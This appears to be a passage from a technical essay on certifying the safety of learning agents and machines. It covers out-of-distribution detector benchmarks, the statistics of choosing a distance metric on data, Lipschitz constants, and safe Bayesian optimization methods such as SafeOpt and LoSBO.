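Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have improved a great deal on the easier tests, but recent evaluations show how much their performance depends on the kind of unfamiliar input.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides the hardest of these tests. ImageNet-1k is a collection of photographs, each meant to show one of 1,000 kinds of thing. An earlier check of its 50,000 validation images left 2,597 without a class. Two annotators examined each of these, a third joined them when they disagreed, and they kept 655 that clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that was originally labeled as an electric ray.

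Rozumnyi and colleagues combined eight trained classifiers with 21 detectors. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, then counted how many unfamiliar images it also accepted. The best combination accepted 64.4 per cent of the unfamiliar images. With 655 images, sampling error is below four percentage points.

They also ran one of the classifiers on older tests. With the best detector for each test, it accepted 1.2 per cent of a set of plant photographs, 16.9 per cent of NINCO, a carefully checked mixed set, and 65.0 per cent of the new images. Suppose an agent's default learner makes ten fatal proposals, all in unfamiliar situations, and the detector misses each one independently at these rates. The agent survives with a probability of 89 per cent at the first rate, 16 per cent at the second and about 3 in 100,000 at the third. A designer who had tested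 only on the plant photographs would not have known about the third figure.

The new images are unusually deceptive, since people had already mislabelled them, and an agent may seldom meet such cases. But when risk jumps at a threshold, the inputs just beyond it are deceptive in the same way.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why distances between features fail. A network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart need not learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. When they showed such a network dogs, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. They then took four ImageNet classifiers and trained a further classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector could not do. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate familiar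 from unfamiliar images in the harder sets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses these features. That claim is somewhat too strong, because their extra classifier was linear and a curved boundary might do better.

In another experiment, they kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a particular set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones, which raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set made the detector worse on others. The improved metric therefore fails the test of moving the hazard, because the experimenters would have chosen a different metric for different unfamiliar images.

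Rozumnyi and colleagues found the same dependence in networks that compare images to words. Such a network can reject an image that matches the name of something outside the 1,000 classes better than any class name. The best network accepted 51.3 per cent of the unfamiliar images when the outside names came from a language model's list of near relatives of each class, but only 6.0 per cent when it had the true names of the things in the test. The features contained most of the information needed to reject these images, but using it required knowing which differences to look for.

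For agents that act over time, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft that a trained agent lands on the Moon. Each detector was fitted to 30 normal flights and then tested on 20 flights for each of nine kinds of fault. To avoid rewarding detectors whose scores simply rise during a flight, the benchmark compared faulty and normal flights at the same time steps.

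| Fault | AUROC of the best detector |
|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensors | 0.999 |
| Every movement larger than it should be | 0.927 |
| Movements that grow too large gradually | 0.869 |
| Sensor readings that arrive late | 0.697 |
| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | 0.636 |

A late reading is an ordinary state, so no distance between single states can reveal it. For such faults, a "situation" has to include some history, or dangerous cases will count as familiar. Mahalanobis distance averaged only 0.649 over the nine faults. The best average, 0.874, came from a detector that predicts the next state and measures the error. It needs the next state, so it raises the alarm after the agent has acted, which is too late if that action was fatal. The experiment covers one trained agent in one simulated task, and choosing the best detector separately for each fault inflates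 the results.

### What it costs to select a metric on data

A designer who has several learned metrics will want to keep the one that fits the known cases. Selecting the metric this way makes the fit weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on the number of candidates, and a short calculation can bound the effect.

Suppose there are M candidate metrics, each with its constant L. The designer also has m independent pairs of situations whose risks are known. A candidate fails on a pair if the risks differ by more than L times the distance. Consider a candidate that fails on more than a fraction p of all pairs. It fits all m test pairs with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−pm). The probability that any such candidate fits them all is therefore at most M · e^(−pm). Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

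p = (ln M + ln 20)/m ≈ (ln M + 3)/m.

So with 95 per cent confidence, any candidate that fits all m pairs fails on at most this fraction of new pairs from the same distribution.

| Candidates | M | Failure bound after 1,000 pairs | Pairs needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metric, fixed beforehand | 1 | 0.3% | 300 |
| A shortlist | 1,000 | 1% | 991 |
| All induced pseudometrics of yes-or-no hazards on the dial | 2⁹⁹⁹ | 70% | about 69,500 |
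| All settings of a network with a million 16-bit weights | 2^16,000,000 | None | about 1.1 billion |

The third row shows why a good fit means little when the metric can copy the hazard. The list of induced pseudometrics includes the true one, so at least one will fit any pairs we observe perfectly, and 1,000 pairs leave a great many others that fit just as well. The last row is only a crude estimate, because many settings of the weights give almost the same distances. But if someone trains the network on other data and fixes it before looking at the pairs, it counts as a single candidate and the first row applies.

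If no candidate fits every pair, the bound is much weaker. For a shortlist of 1,000 metrics and 1,000 test pairs, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chosen metric's failure rate on fresh pairs at seven percentage points above its rate on the test pairs.

All these bounds limit an average, whereas a Lipschitz assumption has to hold for every pair. For the machine whose only fatal setting is 500, with the dial distance and L = 5, the assumption fails for 398 of the 499,500 pairs, those that combine setting 500 with another setting less than 0.2 away. This failure rate of 0.08 per cent is within the bound of 0.3 per cent, so the operator's statistical guarantee is correct even though the machine destroys itself at setting 500. A random sample of 1,000 pairs has a 45 per cent chance of missing all the failures.

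The average also includes many pairs that don't matter for certification. To certify a setting at a tolerance of 0.05, the operator relies on a harmless setting at most ten marks away, and only 2 per cent of all pairs are that close. If a metric fails on 1 per cent of all pairs, the failures could all be among these close pairs, half of which would then violate the assumption. The operator can avoid this by testing only pairs within ten marks of each other, but a sample of 1,000 such pairs would still have a 13 per cent chance of missing the fatal setting.

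### Conditions for a learned metric

To avoid circularity, the designer of a learned metric must keep accident records out of the training data, or hold some back and use them only to check the finished metric. The same applies to the mentor's answers, since they can reveal where the danger is. The check counts in full only the first time, because a designer who looks at the failures, adjusts the network and retests it on the same pairs has added candidates, including the adjustments that different failures would have prompted.

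The designer must also limit the list of candidates and fix it before the check. A list of a thousand pretrained networks is acceptable, as the table shows, but a network that can adjust all its weights to the hazard requires an enormous number of independent pairs. Comparing 45 situations with one another gives 990 pairs, but these are far from independent, because one unusual situation affects 44 of them.

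Finally, the inputs that the agent meets must come from the same distribution as the test pairs. This is the hardest condition to meet, because the agent needs the metric for situations unlike those it has seen. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) proposes a partial check, which is to withhold a section of the training data and verify that the network does not map it to familiar features. An engineer could train on vibration recordings from two of the machine's three gears and check whether the network maps recordings from the third to new features. This requires no accidents, but success with a new gear is little evidence of success with a worn bearing, just as success with plants was little evidence of success with the mislabelled photographs. A designer who relies on the statistical bound therefore has to keep the machine within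 the tested conditions by other means, such as a thermostat that switches it off outside the tested temperature range.

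## Can observations test the assumption?

An author who has fixed a metric d and a constant L has made a claim that two observations can disprove. If two situations x and y satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| > L · d(x, y),

the assumption is false, however well it fits every other pair. On the machine that is fatal at settings 400 to 410, the queries at settings 389 and 410 returned risks of 0 and 1, while L = 5 allowed a difference of 0.105. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.1, two readings at that distance must differ by more than 0.105 + 0.2 = 0.305 to disprove L = 5, and these still do.

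Observations that agree with the assumption prove much less. An operator could confirm it by querying all 1,000 settings, but then no untried settings would be left to predict. If the operator queries fewer, the data give a lower limit on L but no upper limit.

### The steepest slope so far

Suppose the operator responds to the refutation by raising L. The readings changed by 1 over a distance of 0.021, so L must be at least 1/0.021, or about 48. The true constant is 1,000, because the whole change happens between settings 399 and 400. The slope between two settings is an average, so some part of the stretch between them is at least as steep. The largest slope in the data is therefore only a lower bound on L, and more data can only raise it.

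A formula that the American mathematician Edward McShane published in 1934 makes the remaining freedom explicit. Suppose the operator has exact readings y₁, …, yₘ at settings x₁, …, xₘ, and no pair of them disproves L. Define

F(x) = min over i of [ yᵢ + L · d(x, xᵢ) ].

Each bracket is Lipschitz with constant L, so the smallest of them is too. At xⱼ, the bracket for j equals yⱼ. No other bracket can be smaller there, since yᵢ + L · d(xⱼ, xᵢ) < yⱼ would mean that readings i and j disprove L. F therefore passes through every reading. So does the largest of the numbers yᵢ − L · d(x, xᵢ), and every function that fits both the data and L lies between these two. (For a risk function, values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1.)

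Semmes shows that such a function exists by adding one point at a time. Each reading confines the value at the new point to an interval. The triangle inequality implies that any two of these intervals overlap, and intervals on a line that overlap in pairs all share a point.

Data that fit L = 5 also fit every larger constant, but a larger constant can allow much higher risk at untested settings. On the machine whose only fatal setting is 500, the operator finds zero risk at settings 494 and 515. With L = 5, McShane's formula limits the risk at setting 500 to 5 × 0.006 = 0.03. With L = 1,000, the limit is 1. The readings are the same in both cases, so only the choice of L makes setting 500 appear safe.

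### A spike between the samples

Random sampling can make a steep function less plausible, but only if the steep part is wide enough to hit. For example, a smooth dial might run from 0 to 1, with a triangular spike of risk of height 1 and width 0.02. The risk climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.01, so the Lipschitz constant is 100. A uniformly random sample misses the spike with probability 0.98, and 100 independent samples all miss it with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. An operator needs 149 samples for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it.

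Evenly spaced samples do better. With 100 samples from one end of the dial to the other, the gaps are about 0.01, so at least one sample always lands on the spike. But a narrower spike, of width 0.01, fits inside a gap. To choose the spacing, the operator has to know how narrow a spike can be, which for a spike of height 1 is the same as knowing L.

These figures also assume that each sample returns the risk itself. If the operator only runs the machine once at each random setting, a run on the edge of the spike will probably cause no accident. The average risk over the dial is the area of the triangle, 0.01, so the chance of a hundred runs without an accident is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. The operator needs 299 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing an accident.

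### Seeing only whether a catastrophe occurred

Agents usually observe outcomes, not probabilities. Suppose an operator wants to exclude a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe at a single setting with 95 per cent confidence. If the risk is 5 per cent, n independent runs all end safely with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 59, so the operator needs 59 runs without a catastrophe. Each run exposes the machine to the risk, and if the risk is 5 per cent, the test has a 95 per cent chance of destroying the machine. Excluding a risk of 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes 2,995 runs.

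Certifying neighbouring settings takes more runs. Fifty-nine clean runs at one setting limit its risk to 0.05, which is the operator's whole tolerance and leaves no room for higher risk at neighbouring settings. Suppose the operator instead limits the risk at each tested setting to 0.025. With L = 5, the remaining 0.025 covers a distance of 0.005, so each tested setting certifies 11 settings, including itself, and 91 tested settings cover the dial. For 95 per cent confidence that all 91 limits hold, the operator needs 297 clean runs at each tested setting, or 27,027 in total. The same dial needed 48 queries when each query returned the risk itself.

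Until a catastrophe occurs, outcomes can't disprove any L at all, because a risk of zero everywhere fits a clean record and is Lipschitz with every constant. Suppose the operator decides beforehand to run the machine eight times at setting 399 and then once at 400, and to reject L = 5 if only the last run ends in disaster. If the risk at 399 is p, then L = 5 limits the risk at 400 to p + 0.005, so this result has a probability of at most

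(1 − p)⁸ · (p + 0.005),

which stays below 0.046 for every p. The test is statistically sound, but the operator learns that L = 5 is false by losing the machine.

The agent in Plaut and colleagues' papers never observes payoffs, so it sees even less. It can notice that the mentor acted differently in two close situations, which is where local generalization might fail. To find out whether local generalization does fail there, someone has to work out what the other action would have done.

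### Safe Bayesian optimization

Engineers who tune controllers on real machines have worked with unverified constants of this kind for more than a decade. Their best-known method is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It looks for the setting with the best performance, but tries only settings that it has certified to perform at or above a threshold h. It starts from at least one setting already known to be safe, and each round runs as follows:

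1. From the measurements so far, a Gaussian process gives an estimate μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every setting x.
2. The algorithm takes μ(x) − β · σ(x) as a lower bound on performance, where β is a number that sets the width of the uncertainty band.
3. It uses these lower bounds and L to add settings to the safe set, by the inequality given near the beginning.
4. It considers the safe settings that might be the best, and those that might enlarge the safe set, and tries the most uncertain of them.

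The certificate is valid only if the true function stays inside the band everywhere. The formulas for β that guarantee this contain the norm of the function, which measures how strongly the function varies relative to the kernel. The kernel is the formula the Gaussian process uses to calculate how similar two settings are. The user has to supply an upper bound B on the norm.

This bound is closely related to a Lipschitz constant. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, use the inequality

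|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ B · d_k(x, y), where d_k(x, y)² = k(x, x) + k(y, y) − 2k(x, y)

and k is the kernel. The kernel therefore fixes a metric, and B serves as the constant. A user who has to justify B faces the same difficulty as one who has to justify L, but with a quantity that is much harder to picture.

As far as Fiedler and colleagues could tell, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had avoided the difficulty by replacing the valid β with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. This voids the guarantee. To test whether this matters in practice, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. With β = 2, the true function left the band in an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets per function.

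They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function with β = 2 and every other input correct, and 2,862 runs tried an unsafe setting. No run did so with the valid formula for β and the true norm. When they kept the formula but assumed a norm of 2.5 instead of 10, 1,338 runs tried an unsafe setting, although the formula was set to allow failure in at most 1 per cent of runs. The table gives their results for all 100 functions. Performance is the share of the distance from the threshold to the maximum that the algorithm's final choice covered.

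| Algorithm | What the user supplied | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, valid β | Norm of 2.5, too low | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, valid β | Norm of 10, correct | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, valid β | Norm of 20, too high | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
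| LoSBO | Bounds on slope and noise | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

The 2,862 and 1,338 unsafe runs match the column for the worst function, so the single function was an unfavourable example. But someone with one machine faces only one function, which may be the bad one. With the norm of 2.5, the average failure rate is within the permitted 1 per cent, but the rate for the worst function is 13 times that limit. Guessing high is safe, but when the assumed norm was twice the true one, more than two thirds of the runs could not begin exploring.

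The metric can be wrong as well as the constant. A kernel's length scale sets the unit in which it measures distance, so overstating the length scale by a factor of four shrinks short distances to about a quarter. When Fiedler and colleagues did this, unsafe runs appeared again even with the correct norm. (They report 12.57 per cent of all runs but only 943 in 10,000 for the worst function. At least one of these figures must be wrong, since an average can't exceed the worst case.)

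### A known slope instead of a known norm

The last row of the table is the remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO). It still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe setting to try, but no longer uses it to decide what is safe. If a trial at x returns the measurement y, and the noise never exceeds E, a setting x′ counts as safe when

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

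This is SafeOpt's rule with y − E in place of the Gaussian process's bound. If E is correct, the true performance at x can't fall below y − E, and if L is also correct, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting, whatever β is. The user can therefore choose β for speed alone, which helps to explain why LoSBO also performed best.

Its record of zero violations follows from this proof, so it can't show that a user would find a correct L. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function by taking the steepest slope on a fine grid and multiplying it by 1.1, which nobody can do for an unknown machine. They argue for L because engineers can interpret a slope limit and relate it to what they know, whereas nobody has a practical way to derive a norm from engineering knowledge. They leave practitioners to judge each case, and conclude that in practice SafeOpt and its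 relatives produce "cautious behavior" and don't ensure hard safety constraints.

They also reject estimating L during the run, because the trials needed for the estimate must already be safe. As with the earlier binned estimate, the measured slope is zero until a trial falls in the fatal band. An operator who starts at the harmless setting 200, assumes L = 5 and moves up the dial ten settings at a time sees no sign of danger until the trial at setting 400 destroys the machine.

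This is a general problem with learning smoothness from safe trials, which may show only gentle slopes. Tokmak and colleagues point out that the steepest changes tend to lie in the unsafe region. They give the example of a system that multiplies its deviation from equilibrium by a constant a at every step. After 100,000 steps, the deviation shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size if a = 0.9999, but grows about 22,000-fold if a = 1.0001.

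### Bounds estimated from data

Tokmak and colleagues (2025) nevertheless replace the guessed norm with an estimate. After each trial, their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise, calculates their norms and sets B to one of the largest. With the parameters they chose, the theorem gives 99 per cent confidence that B is large enough with a probability of at least 90 per cent. In a test on 200 artificial functions, B was too small twice. The algorithm also tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, for 30 rounds without an unsafe trial.

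The theorem assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the generated ones. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that one can "never have access to nature's probability space" and that the generated functions amount to a prior belief about the true one. Like the generated functions, the test functions were random combinations of kernel functions, so the two failures in 200 show how the method performs when that belief is roughly right. If the generator almost never produces a function with a cliff just outside the explored region, the method won't allow for one.

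A later method needs no smoothness constant. In *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) let the user choose the building blocks of the random functions, which can include step functions. The highest and lowest generated values at each setting form the band. The researchers too tuned a real pendulum without a violation. They note that existing estimates of norms and Lipschitz constants are either heuristic or carry guarantees that hold only on average over functions, and they accept that their own guarantee depends on the chosen model. An engineer who suspects a range of fatal settings at an unknown gear change can include functions with such a range among those generated, but the band will exclude that possibility if the engineer doesn't suspect it.

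Other recent work still takes the constants as given. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) give an agent a cautious fallback policy, which takes over when the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast would exceed the safety budget. The fallback can come from a simulator with a known error limit, but the safety theorem also assumes a known norm bound and known Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the reward and the cost. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) likewise assumes a known L, though it notes that L can be more intuitive to estimate from data. A review from September 2026, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reports that engineers have applied the Lipschitz method to car steering control, but describes finding an upper bound on L as "not trivial".

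These methods let users revise a bound as data arrive and express beliefs that a single slope can't capture. But none of them gives an upper limit on an unknown function from finitely many measurements without assuming something about how the function was generated.

### Evidence for a stated constant

The upper limit has to come from knowledge that also covers the untried settings, such as a physical law. Suppose the strain on the machine's shaft equals the square of the dial position, which runs from 0 to 1. The strain then changes by at most 2 per unit of dial distance. Suppose also that shafts vary in strength, and that the share of shafts that break within any range of strain is at most 2.5 times the width of that range. The risk at a setting is the share of shafts that break at or below the strain there, so it changes by at most 2.5 × 2 = 5 per unit of dial distance. This gives L =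 5 without requiring any accidents.

An inspector can check each step of such a derivation separately, because engineers can measure the strain at harmless settings and break spare shafts on a test bench. The derivation also shows when L = 5 would fail. If the factory made every shaft equally strong, the risk would jump from 0 to 1 at one setting, and no L would be large enough. The operator would then have to work with strain instead of risk. The derivation covers only failures that the law describes, so it would miss a resonance that nobody included.

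A simulator's value as evidence depends on what the operator knows about its error. If the simulated risk is never wrong by more than u, the real risk at every simulated setting is at most the simulated risk plus u, and this bound doesn't require L. More often, the operator knows the error only at settings tried on both the simulator and the real system. Bounding the error at other settings requires a limit on how fast it can change, which is another Lipschitz assumption and needs its own support.

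Near misses provide more information per run than accidents do. Suppose a shaft never breaks without its strain first exceeding 0.8, and at most one in fifty such excursions ends in a break. Fifty-nine runs without an excursion show, with 95 per cent confidence, that excursions occur in at most 5 per cent of runs, and so that breaks occur in at most 0.1 per cent. Establishing the same limit by counting breaks would take 2,995 runs without a break. The shorter test works only if the one-in-fifty figure holds at the setting in question, not just where someone measured it. Strain readings can also disprove a claimed limit on the slope of the strain before anything breaks.

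Finally, the author can ask others to look for counterexamples to the assumption, rather than sampling at random. A counterexample is a pair of situations that are close under the metric but differ in risk by more than the assumption allows. Testers might compare a sound shaft with one that has a hairline crack, or the settings on either side of a gear change. The testers should not be the people who chose the metric, and they need a simulator or expendable copies of the machine.

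The testers' failure to find such a pair is stronger evidence for L if they were likely to find one that existed. The author can estimate that likelihood by planting known violations in the simulator and counting how many the testers find. Suppose the author starts with a 20 per cent doubt about L. If the testers find 18 of 20 planted violations but no real one, the doubt falls to 0.02/0.82, or 2.4 per cent. If they find only 2 of the 20 and no real one, it falls only to 18 per cent. This calculation assumes that real violations are as easy to find as planted ones, so some of the planted ones should be as narrow as a single fatal setting among a thousand.
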